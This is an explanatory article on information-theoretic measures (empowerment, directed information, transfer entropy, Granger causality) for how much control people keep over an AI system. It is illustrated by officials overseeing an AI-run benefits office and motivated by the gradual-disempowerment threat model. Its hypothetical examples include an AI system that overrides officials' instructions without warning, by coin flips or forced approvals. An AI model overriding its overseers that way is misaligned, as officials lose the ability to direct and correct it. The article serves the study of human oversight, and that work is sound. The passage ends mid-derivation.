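# Empowerment and directed information as measures of an agent's causal control over its environment

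## Measuring control in bits: the background

Empowerment and directed information are quantities from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Researchers use them to measure, in bits, how much an agent affects its surroundings. An agent here is anything that observes and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a person or an AI system. Empowerment measures how much the agent's possible actions could change its surroundings, while directed information measures how much the actions it took help predict what happened next.

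Suppose a city hands the daily running of its benefits office to an AI system, while a committee of officials stays formally in charge. The officials issue instructions, and the system decides on applications. Someone outside the office could not tell from the organisation chart whether the officials still affect what the service does. A high rate of agreement between instructions and decisions would not show this either, since the system might have decided the same way without the instructions, or the officials might have slipped into instructing whatever the system was about to do.

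AI safety researchers ask a larger version of this question. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. On their account, people steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. AI that replaces this labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence. The argument is based on incentives and remains open to dispute. Testing it requires a way to compare degrees of influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for attempts to estimate how disempowered people are.

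### The switch example

In the simplest case that still contains the problem, a person sets a switch to 0 or 1, an AI system acts, and an outcome of 0 or 1 follows. In the benefits office, an official sets the switch each morning for one application, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the outcome is what the service does with the application.

The unit of measurement comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

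H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If an official uses both settings equally often, the switch has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount that a relay with two stable positions can store. If the official chooses approval nine days in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because an onlooker can guess the setting fairly well. If the switch never moves, its entropy is 0.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the switch S and the outcome O it is the entropy of the outcome minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the setting is known:

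I(S;O) = H(O) − H(O|S).

Suppose the official uses both settings equally often. If the service always follows the switch, knowing the setting removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a coin toss decides the outcome instead, the mutual information is 0 because knowing the setting doesn't help predict the outcome.

Between these extremes, the figure falls faster than one might expect. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in every hundred. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits a second, but the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, so the correct figure is 919. Similarly, if a service departs from the switch at random on one day in a hundred, the figure is 0.92 bits a day. It drops to 0.53 bits for departures on one day in ten, and to 0.19 for one day in four. At one day in two it reaches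 zero, although half the outcomes still match the switch by luck. If an office reports that 75 per cent of its decisions match instructions, the instructions could therefore account for about a fifth of a bit per decision.

In this theory, a channel is whatever links an input to an output, and it is fully described by the probability of each output given each input. The service is a channel from switch to outcome. The mutual information depends on both the service's behaviour and how often the official uses each setting, which is not part of the channel's description. Channel capacity removes this dependence on the official's habits, because it is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. A service that always follows the switch has a capacity of 1 bit, and one that ignores it has a capacity of 0. If the official leaves the switch at 1 for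 a whole year, the mutual information is 0, but the capacity is still 1 bit every day if the service would have followed a change.

Capacity is important because Shannon proved that suitable coding lets a noisy channel carry information at any rate below its capacity with errors as rare as desired, and that no coding can do so at a higher rate. This guarantee holds for long messages spread over many uses of the channel. It is of little help to an official who needs one particular application approved today. If the service errs one day in a hundred, the chance of approval is 99 per cent, and no code can improve it.

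### Why feedback blurs the direction of influence

So far the influence has run one way, from switch to outcome. An agent in the world also sees results and responds to them. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes this as a perception-action loop and unrolls it into a sequence of time steps. At each step, the agent's sensor captures some information about the state of the world, and the agent chooses an action based on that reading. The action and the current state together produce the next state, which the sensor then reads. The official is in such a loop if she looks at yesterday's decision before setting the switch today.

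Mutual information is symmetric, so the switch setting gives as much information about the outcome as the outcome gives about the setting. This is a serious defect in a loop, because the measure can't separate the official's effect on the service from the service's effect on her. The monograph *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sequence of fair coin tosses and a copy shifted by one step. The same example can be applied to the benefits office. In one case, the service ignores the switch and tosses a coin each day, and the official sets the switch to match the previous day's outcome. In the other, the official tosses the coin to choose her setting, and the service follows it a day later. Over 100 days, the two records share 99 bits in both cases, even though the official has no effect on the outcomes in the first and determines nearly all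 of them in the second.

Timing distinguishes these two cases, since the copy always comes a day after the original. Directed information uses this order, so from switch to outcome it is 0 bits in the first office and 99 bits in the second. In real offices, the order of events can be harder to interpret. A service that has learned an official's habits may prepare its decision the night before, so that the decision appears first in the log even though her past behaviour shaped it. When two parties keep adjusting to each other, each one's actions help predict the other's, and the analyst must work out how much influence runs in each direction.

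### Observation and intervention

Mutual information can also overstate control even when the order of events is known. Suppose that the official and the service both receive the same risk score each morning. The official sets the switch to 1 when the score is good. An hour later the service approves the application when the score is good, without consulting the switch. If half the scores are good, the official uses both settings equally often, and the service's decision matches her setting every day. The mutual information is 1 bit a day, but she has no influence on the service.

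Finding this out requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. If an auditor sets the switch by tossing a coin, whatever the risk score, the outcome will match the switch only half the time, and the mutual information between the auditor's settings and the outcomes will be 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing the switch from setting it. In this office, p(O=1 | S=1), the probability of approval when we observe the switch at 1, equals 1, while p(O=1 | do(S=1)), the probability of approval when somebody sets the switch to 1, equals one half.

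Methods that use prediction without intervention reach conclusions that depend on which variables were recorded. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, stress that a new measurement can overturn such a conclusion. Here, recording the risk score would overturn it, because the switch adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known. But an outsider who does not know the score exists has no reason to ask for it.

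For this reason *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the measure, defines the channel by what happens under intervention. It allows ordinary observed data where one can rule out both a common cause of the action and the outcome and any influence of the outcome on the action. Researchers can check this in a laboratory simulation because they built it. In a working benefits office, checking means giving some instructions that nobody would otherwise have given, which could affect real applicants.

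### Could, did and wanted

Much confusion about "control" comes from mixing up what an agent could bring about, what its recorded actions did bring about, and whether it got what it wanted. Capacity under intervention measures the first. Mutual information or directed information in the record is evidence about the second, and it is good evidence if there are no hidden causes. Neither quantity involves what the agent wants. The table gives the figures for several versions of the office, assuming that the official wants whatever she sets.

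| Version of the office | Capacity under intervention (bits a day) | Mutual information in the record (bits a day) | Days on which she gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service follows the switch; she uses both settings equally | 1 | 1 | All |
| Service follows the switch; she always sets approval | 1 | 0 | All |
| Service does the reverse of the switch; she uses both settings equally | 1 | 1 | None |
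| Service and official both follow the same risk score, half the scores being good | 0 | 1 | All |
| Service approves everything; she always sets approval | 0 | 0 | All |
| Service tosses a coin; she uses both settings equally | 0 | 0 | Half |

The second and fifth versions leave identical logs, a year of approvals set and approvals given. The official could change course tomorrow in one version but not in the other, and an outsider cannot determine by any analysis of the log which version produced it.

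The reversed switch poses another problem, because it scores the maximum on both measures even though the official gets the opposite of what she asks for every day. The full capacity is still correct, since she can get what she wants by reversing her setting once she notices the pattern. Until she notices, she is worse off than an official whose service tosses a coin. How useful the capacity is to her depends on whether she knows how the channel behaves, and the number of bits does not include that knowledge.

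### Where the measures came from

Shannon built his theory for messages travelling from a sender to a receiver. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Hans Marko extended it to two parties in dialogue, with a separate quantity for the information passing in each direction. Tsur and colleagues recount that he applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys and distinguished a "dictator" pattern from a "hero" pattern. In the dictator pattern, one monkey produces more information of its own than the other and also passes more across. In the hero pattern, both produce about the same amount, but one passes more to the other than it receives. James Massey took up the idea in 1990 after noticing that the standard definition of a memoryless channel, one whose output depends only on the current input, implicitly excluded feedback. He gave directed information its present form and showed that its maximum sets an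 upper limit on the capacity of a channel with feedback.

A second line of research began with prediction. In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one series of measurements causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other. One of his examples was the morning temperature in Boston and Albany, where weather generally travels from west to east. The economist Clive Granger turned the proposal into a statistical test. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber named an information-theoretic measure of the same kind transfer entropy. Amblard and Michel point out that the measure had already appeared in other fields under other names.

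Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, in research on artificial life. They wanted a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an organism, one that would not have to be redesigned for every species and task. They thought that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owner more options. Counting the available actions would not measure those options, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as the input of a channel and its later sensor readings as the output, and defined empowerment as the channel's capacity. An agent with zero empowerment cannot make any difference that it can perceive. They wrote that mutual information is symmetric and therefore "acausal", whereas capacity presupposes complete control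 over the input and so has a direction.

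## Empowerment: what an agent could bring about

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's possible action sequences to a later state of the world. The number of steps between the first action and that later state is the horizon, n. If the world is now in state x₀ and the agent takes actions A₁ to Aₙ, which end in state Xₙ, its n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(x₀) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Xₙ | x₀),

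where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The channel gives the probability of each later state if somebody set the actions from outside.

The formula treats a whole sequence of actions as one input. An official who sets one switch each day has 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences in a week. In this "open-loop" form, she fixes the sequence in advance and does not look at the results until the end. For an agent that sees results as it acts, researchers define closed-loop empowerment, which requires directed information.

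### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one final state. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the final state, which is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

For example, an agent in a room of three by three cells can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. A step into a wall has no effect. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach and the resulting empowerment.

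| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 8 cells, 3.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

From the centre, the agent can choose among 25 two-step sequences, which lead to only nine final cells. Five of the sequences end back at the centre, but only two end at each corner. If the agent chose uniformly at random among the 25, the mutual information would be 3.10 bits, slightly below the capacity of 3.17. The maximising distribution shifts probability towards the sequences that end in corners, so that all nine cells are equally likely.

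An agent that seeks empowerment uses that distribution only to score the state and, as Salge and colleagues point out, does not draw its actions from it. A typical controller computes the empowerment of each state it could enter next and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest value. With a horizon of two steps, such an agent walks to the centre of the room and stays there, although the maximising distribution at the centre would send it to a corner four times in nine. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare this to a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, report that agents maximising empowerment tend to settle into deterministic behaviour with little variety,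 so a high score doesn't imply that the agent uses its options.

### Two overrides of the switch

Counting states no longer works when the same action can have several results. Suppose the AI system in the benefits office replaces the official's choice with a coin flip on 20 per cent of days, without warning. Half of those flips agree with her choice, so the outcome matches the switch on 90 per cent of days. The system treats both settings alike, so using them equally often is optimal, and the capacity is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits a day, almost half less than the 1 bit a day she would have without the coin flips.

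Suppose instead that the system forces approval on half the days and follows the switch on the others. An instruction to approve always succeeds, and an instruction to refuse succeeds half the time. If she uses both settings equally often, the outcome matches the switch on 75 per cent of days and the mutual information is 0.311 bits. A service that departs from the switch at random on one day in four also matches it 75 per cent of the time, but the mutual information is 0.19 bits. Forced approvals reduce the mutual information less because the errors are all approvals, so whenever the service refuses an application, she must have set the switch to refuse.

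Choosing the two settings equally often is no longer optimal. Refusal is the unreliable setting, so she conveys more information by choosing it less often. If she refuses with probability q, the service refuses with probability q/2, and the mutual information is H(q/2) − q. Its maximum, the capacity, is 0.322 bits at q = 0.4.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Most channels have too many actions for a formula like this. The usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It works as follows:

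1. Give every action the same weight. Any starting weights will do as long as none is zero, because the algorithm multiplies weights and can never revive a zero.
2. For each action a, calculate how far its results differ from the average results under the current weights: d(a) = Σ p(x|a) log₂ [p(x|a) / p(x)].
3. Multiply each action's weight by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
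4. Repeat until the weighted average of the d values, which is the mutual information, stops changing.

In the office with forced approvals, equal weights make the service refuse a quarter of the time and approve three quarters. For the refusal setting, d(0) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208. For the approval setting, d(1) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. Their average is the 0.311 bits found above. The multipliers are 1.155 and 1.333, so the weight on refusal falls from 0.5 to 1.155/(1.155 + 1.333) = 0.464, and the mutual information rises to 0.317 bits. The next two updates bring the weight to 0.441 and 0.426, and it converges to 0.4. At that point both d values equal 0.322, so moving weight from one setting to the other would not increase the mutual information.

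Salge and colleagues write the multiplier as e to the power d but use base-2 logarithms. That form is correct only if d is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With d in bits, the first update gives 0.448 instead of 0.464, though in this example the weights still converge to the same values.

The maximisation adds only a hundredth of a bit here, but it can add much more. Jung and colleagues consider an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it rarely takes the last action, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can choose either state and the maximising distribution gives each a probability of one half.

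### What the agent knows about the present state

In both cases, the official had no warning of an override. If she learned each morning whether the system would override her that day, we could calculate her empowerment separately for days with and without an override, then take the average. With the coin flips, she would have 1 bit on four days in five and 0 bits on the fifth, for an average of 0.8 bits instead of 0.531. With the forced approvals, the average would be 0.5 bits instead of 0.322.

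Salge and colleagues cite a proof that average empowerment with full knowledge of the state is never lower than empowerment calculated without it, and that partial knowledge gives a figure in between. Suppose a service follows an official's switch on half of all days and reverses it on the rest, in no visible pattern. The official's capacity is then 0. If the official were told each morning which kind of day it was, the capacity would rise to 1 bit, the maximum for a two-position switch, even though the service would respond to the switch exactly as before. An assessor who reports one figure for the office therefore has to specify what the officials know when they act.

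### Horizon, sensors and resolution

The score also depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. In the table above, the centre of the small room scores 2.32 bits at one step, the same as a cell in an open field, because the walls are out of reach. At four steps every cell scores the same, so the measure no longer distinguishes a corner from the centre. Salge and colleagues call this second problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one position to another. They also report work by Anthony and colleagues in which an agent could push a box around a grid. Empowerment generally tracked how central a state was among all possible states, but not when the box was too far away to reach within the horizon.

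In the benefits office, the right horizon depends on what the official is supposed to influence. If a tribunal later rehears every case without regard to the first decision, her capacity is 1 bit on the day of the decision and 0 once the tribunal has ruled.

To show the effect of sensors, Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment in four versions of a grid world containing a box. When the agent could push and perceive the box, empowerment was higher near it, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere. The agent changed the world just as much, but it could not tell the results apart. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent perceived it.

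In this original form, empowerment measures influence that the agent can perceive. An official who determines every decision but never learns any result would score 0. To count her influence, an analyst can treat the decisions themselves as the channel's output. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, makes this choice explicit by defining empowerment relative to an output variable as well as a horizon, and counts only the action sequences that fit within a fixed budget. The input must also be modelled correctly. In his tests on a very small simulated world, treating an outside schedule as the agent's own choice gave 1 bit of empowerment, when the correct model gave 0.

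Measured empowerment also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, a step either way still rounds to 1, so the agent seems to have no influence. At 1.5, a step down rounds to 1 and a step up rounds to 2, so it seems to have 1 bit of empowerment. Only the rounding produces this difference, since the line is the same everywhere. When data are scarce, very fine divisions cause the opposite error, because each action appears to have its own result and every state gets the maximum score.

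### Continuous states and large systems

With continuous states and no noise, capacity can be infinite, because an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single position. In a computer simulation, capacity would instead be the logarithm of the number of action sequences, almost regardless of the state. Researchers therefore usually add noise, and its size determines how far apart two results must be to count as different. Jung and colleagues found no principled way to set the noise and the horizon, and adjusted both by trial and error for each task.

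The method keeps a finite list of action sequences and assumes that the results of each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It then runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, estimating each d value from random samples. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, going from three steps to five raises the number of sequences from 125 to 3,125 and multiplies the computation by 625.

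A faster method assumes that the later state responds roughly linearly to the actions, with Gaussian noise added. A standard matrix technique, the singular value decomposition, then splits the system into independent channels. Each channel has a gain gᵢ, the square of its singular value, which says how strongly the agent's effort shows up against noise of variance 1. The agent has a total power P to divide among the channels, and its empowerment is

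C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P.

The solution is called water-filling. All power goes first to the channel with the highest gain. Each additional unit of power adds less capacity than the one before, and once another unit there would add no more than a first unit in the next channel, the two channels share the rest. Suppose one state has channels with gains of 4 and 1. With a total power of 0.5, the first channel gets all of it and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With a total power of 2, the first gets 1.375 and the second 0.625, for a capacity of 1.70 bits.

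A second state, whose two channels both have a gain of 2.5, has an empowerment of 0.70 bits at the lower power and 1.81 bits at the higher, so the ranking of the two states reverses. Salge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations of a pendulum. An agent's strength can therefore affect which of two situations gives it more empowerment.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, avoid adding noise by defining the empowerment of a deterministic vehicle as the logarithm of the volume it can reach without a collision. They set the horizon to the time the vehicle needs to stop from full speed. In simulated flights through 100 obstacle layouts, a drone trained on an ordinary navigation reward succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Drones whose reward also included empowerment succeeded 89 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the term's weight, but flew somewhat more slowly. Daubt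 and Redder did not compare the method with other approaches to safe navigation. The empowerment score also depends on the unit of volume, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a single score is not a number of bits of influence.

For systems with very many states, researchers turn to neural networks. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, used networks to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state, so that a formula could replace most of the sampling. They tested the method only on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende took a different route the same year, and, as Daubt and Redder recount, used a variational lower bound on empowerment as a reward for learning agents. A bound of this kind relies on a second model, q, which guesses the action from the state that followed:

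I(A;X) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|x).

The bound gets closer to the true value as the guesses improve. In the office with forced approvals and equal use of the switch, a perfect guesser that saw an approval would assign probability two thirds to the approval setting, and the bound would equal the true 0.311 bits. A guesser that assigned it probability 0.9 would give a bound of only 0.09 bits. A low estimate may therefore be due to a poor model rather than a powerless agent.

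Contrastive estimates rely on recognition rather than guessing. A network learns to pick the state that followed an action from a set that also contains states from other occasions. The better it does, the more information the states must carry about the actions. In the most common version, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ of the number of candidates, so a set of 64 can show at most 6 bits. Both kinds of estimate apply only to the distribution of actions that produced the data, so finding the capacity also requires a search over distributions, which is often the hardest part of the calculation.

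### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour. It leaves out the search for the action distribution that maximises this information, and is easier to estimate than the capacity.

The main drawback of this measure is that it does not distinguish habit from inability. An official who approves every application scores 0, even if the service would have complied with any refusal. If she approves nine applications in ten on their merits, she scores 0.47 bits, less than the 1 bit she would score by tossing a coin.

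In an example from Jung and colleagues, the loss grows with the horizon. The world has three states, one of which is a trap that no action can leave. From one of the other states, the agent's two actions lead to different states, so it has two distinguishable futures. If it picks every sequence of actions equally often, the effective number of distinguishable futures falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap. With the maximisation, the number stays at 2 throughout. An agent acting at random would therefore appear to have almost no control over five steps, although it could still choose whether to avoid the trap.

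Effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment if the agent chooses its actions independently of everything else that affects the result. Otherwise, as in the office with the shared risk score, it may overestimate empowerment.

### Early experiments

Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze with a horizon of five steps. Scores ranged from 3.46 bits, for cells from which the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, for those from which it could reach 46. In an open field, it could have reached 61. Cells with high scores tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, even though the scores were calculated over only five steps. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody has established in which environments such a local score reflects the global layout.

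Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was higher around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was on board, because the pick-up and drop-off actions have an effect only in those places. A programmer would normally give the taxi these same places as subgoals.

The balancing experiments attracted attention because useful behaviour appeared without any stated goal. In one, a pendulum hung from a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller chose whichever action led to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there, almost as directly as a controller that Jung and colleagues had optimised for that purpose. The same approach kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds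 from a wide range of starting positions. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because no action makes any difference to it. A two-link model of a gymnast, driven only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it, but the researchers had supplied a ready-made balancing action from conventional control engineering for this task.

These results are weaker evidence for a general principle than they may seem. In all three tasks, staying in motion or staying upright was both the natural goal and the way to keep options open. Jung and colleagues say that empowerment suits this kind of problem particularly well. In the pendulum simulations Salge and colleagues describe, a higher power limit made the pendulum stay at the bottom, because a strong motor can move it anywhere from there. They add that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a desired state that offers few options.

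### Several agents at once

Empowerment becomes harder to define when several agents act on the same outcome, because each agent's score can depend on the others' behaviour as well as on the environment. Suppose two officials each have a switch, and the service approves an application only if both choose approval. If the second official uses both settings equally often and independently of the first, the first can always secure a refusal but can secure an approval only half the time. Her capacity is 0.322 bits, the same as under forced approvals with the two outcomes exchanged. It rises to 1 bit if her colleague always chooses approval and falls to 0 if her colleague always chooses refusal.

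Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* by treating the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. They approximate the system as linear and run water-filling for each agent in turn, repeating until no agent can raise its own capacity by changing only its own distribution. The resulting scores describe a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best reply to the others'.

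Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by an agent. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually held itself upright and restrained the weaker one through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both stand upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than a single dominant agent. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead, the other reached the upright position with motors that would otherwise have been too weak.

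In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the ordinary flocking rules made them all move in the same direction, and average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average stayed higher. In another test, all but one of 100 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock, while the others aligned with each other and lost their own freedom of direction.

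## Directed information and transfer entropy: what the record shows

An auditor cannot compute empowerment from the benefits office's logs alone, because they cover only the instructions officials chose to give. The auditor can use the logs to measure how much those instructions help predict the decisions that followed. Mutual information would also count instructions that copy earlier decisions, so the auditor needs directed information, which compares the records of instructions and decisions one step at a time.

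### Massey's sum

Let S₁…Sₙ be an official's settings over n days and O₁…Oₙ the outcomes, with each setting made before that day's outcome. Massey's directed information from settings to outcomes is

I(Sⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(S₁…Sₜ ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

Each term takes an onlooker who already knows the earlier outcomes. It gives the number of bits by which the settings so far, including that day's, reduce the onlooker's uncertainty about the day's outcome. Tsur and colleagues also write the sum as a difference between two entropies:

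I(Sⁿ → Oⁿ) = H(Oⁿ) − H(Oⁿ ‖ Sⁿ).

The double bar stands for causal conditioning, which predicts each outcome from earlier outcomes and the settings made so far. Ordinary conditioning, written with a single bar, also uses settings made after the outcome. This is the only difference between directed information and mutual information.

Massey showed that the mutual information splits into a forward part and a backward part:

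I(Sⁿ ; Oⁿ) = I(Sⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ⁻¹ → Sⁿ).

The backward part adds up, day by day, how much the earlier outcomes help predict the next setting, given the earlier settings. Neither part can be negative, so directed information never exceeds mutual information.

A two-day example shows the split. Suppose the service ignores the switch and tosses a fair coin each day. The official chooses her first setting at random and copies the first outcome for her second setting. The mutual information between settings and outcomes is 1 bit, because the second setting matches the first outcome and nothing else in the record is related. The forward part is 0 on both days, because her settings don't help predict either toss. The backward part, from the service to the official, accounts for the whole bit. It is 0 for the first setting, which no outcome precedes, and 1 bit for the second, which the first outcome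 fully determines.

The table compares this case with three others.

| Service | Official's second setting | Mutual information | Forward part | Backward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each day | Copies the first outcome | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows the switch | Copies the first outcome | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the switch, with a random error one day in ten | Copies the first outcome | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.47 |
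| Always follows the switch | Chosen at random | 2 bits | 2 | 0 |

In each of the first three records, the official's settings and the outcomes share exactly 1 bit, although she has no influence in the first and full influence in the second. In the third, 0.47 bits flow backward, from outcomes to settings, because errors in the first outcome carry over into her second setting.

The second row also shows a limitation of directed information, which counts only what the earlier outcomes leave uncertain. The service obeys on both days, but the forward part is 1 bit instead of 2 because the official repeats the first outcome, so anyone who knows it can already predict the second. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note the extreme case in which a person who pursues a known goal by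 a fixed rule generates no directed information, even if every action takes effect.

The split also depends on whether the setting or the outcome comes first each day. Suppose the log gives dates but no times, the setting and the outcome match every day, and their shared value is as random as a new coin toss each day. The forward part is 1 bit a day if the settings came first, but that bit belongs to the backward part if the outcomes did. Tsur and colleagues separate out this same-day link as "instantaneous information", leaving one part for the effect of past settings on outcomes and another for the effect of past outcomes on settings. In this log, all the mutual information is instantaneous, so finer timestamps are needed to determine its direction.

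### Transfer entropy and history lengths

Directed information uses the entire history at every step, which becomes impractical in a long record. Transfer entropy measures a single step and cuts off both histories:

T(k, l) = I(Sₜ₋ₖ…Sₜ₋₁ ; Oₜ | Oₜ₋ₗ…Oₜ₋₁).

Here k is the number of past settings the analyst uses and l is the number of past outcomes. If the statistics of the two records do not change over time, the directed information per step converges to the transfer entropy with unlimited histories plus the instantaneous information per step.

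Transfer entropy can miss obvious influence because it leaves out the instantaneous part. If the official sets the switch at random each morning and the service obeys that afternoon, the directed information is 1 bit a day, but the transfer entropy with daily steps is 0, because yesterday's setting does not affect today's decision. An analyst can correct this by moving the settings back one step in the record, so that the morning's setting counts as part of the past.

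Transfer entropy also depends on the history lengths, k for settings and l for outcomes. If the service acts on each random setting two days late, the transfer entropy is 0 with k = 1 and 1 bit with k = 2. Too short a history of outcomes can make the official appear to influence the service when she doesn't. Suppose the service ignores the switch and repeats its own decision from two days earlier, with a random change one time in ten, while the official sets the switch each morning to match yesterday's outcome. With k = 1 and l = 1, the transfer entropy from her to the service is 0.53 bits a day, because her last setting is a copy of the outcome the service is about to repeat, and l = 1 leaves that outcome out. With l = 2, the transfer entropy is 0.

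Such errors can occur even when the analyst knows how far back the service and the official look. Tsur and colleagues explain that the outcomes alone may depend on a longer past than the two records together. If the analyst then cuts both histories at the shorter length, the estimate is too high because it omits some of what the outcomes' own past would have predicted.

### Granger causality

Granger's test makes the same kind of comparison as transfer entropy, but it compares the errors of two forecasts, usually made by linear regression. The first uses only the past of the series being predicted, and the second also uses the past of the other series.

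For jointly Gaussian processes, the two approaches are equivalent. If v₁ is the variance of the first forecast's error and v₂ that of the second, then

transfer entropy = ½ log₂ (v₁ / v₂).

If adding the second series halves the variance of the forecast error, the transfer entropy is half a bit per step. Transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent for Gaussian processes because means, variances and covariances describe such processes completely, so no forecast can do better than the best linear one.

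Linear regression can miss a great deal of influence when the variables are not Gaussian. Suppose the official sets the switch at random and the service approves an application whenever her last two settings differed. Neither setting is correlated with the outcome on its own, so a linear regression on them detects no influence. The transfer entropy with k = 2 is 1 bit a day, the maximum for a binary decision.

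### Adding a third record

Any of these measures can take account of a third record Z by adding it to what the onlooker already knows. The causally conditioned directed information is

I(Sⁿ → Oⁿ ‖ Zⁿ) = Σ I(S₁…Sₜ ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁, Z₁…Zₜ).

In the office where the official and the service both follow a risk score, this conditioning correctly lowers the figure from 1 bit a day to 0. But in an office where a clerk passes the official's instructions to the service word for word, conditioning on the clerk's messages also gives 0, which is misleading because the official still determines every decision.

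Conditioning can also raise the figure. Suppose an official and her supervisor each set a switch at random each day, and the service approves only when the two settings match. The official's settings alone provide 0 bits about the outcomes, but they provide 1 bit a day once the supervisor's settings are known, and the same is true of the supervisor's. A chain rule divides the joint influence of two sources into the directed information from the first and the directed information from the second given the first. Here it assigns the entire bit to whichever person the analyst adds second, so the analyst cannot tell from these figures who has more influence.

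Tsur and colleagues cite a proof that conditioning on one more variable changes the directed information by at most that variable's entropy. A hidden fact with two possible values, such as which of two software versions ran all year, can therefore change the total directed information for the year by at most 1 bit. A hidden score that varies daily can have much more entropy over the year, so it could change the total by hundreds of bits.

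The choice of the receiving series also matters when instructions pass through an AI system. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) applies directed information to the link between a message and the receiver's next command. It distinguishes this measure from empowerment, because information may change an action without changing what the system can accomplish. For example, an official's memo might alter every step an AI system takes to process an application without altering the decision.

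### Channels with feedback

Massey's limit on capacity applies when the sender sees each output before choosing the next input. Mutual information would overstate how much the sender can convey, because it also counts the dependence created when inputs copy earlier outputs.

To derive the limit, let M be the message, A₁…Aₙ the sender's inputs and O₁…Oₙ the outputs. The argument has four steps:

1. The information that the outputs give about the message is the sum of the terms I(M ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁).
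2. Adding the inputs so far to the message cannot lower any term.
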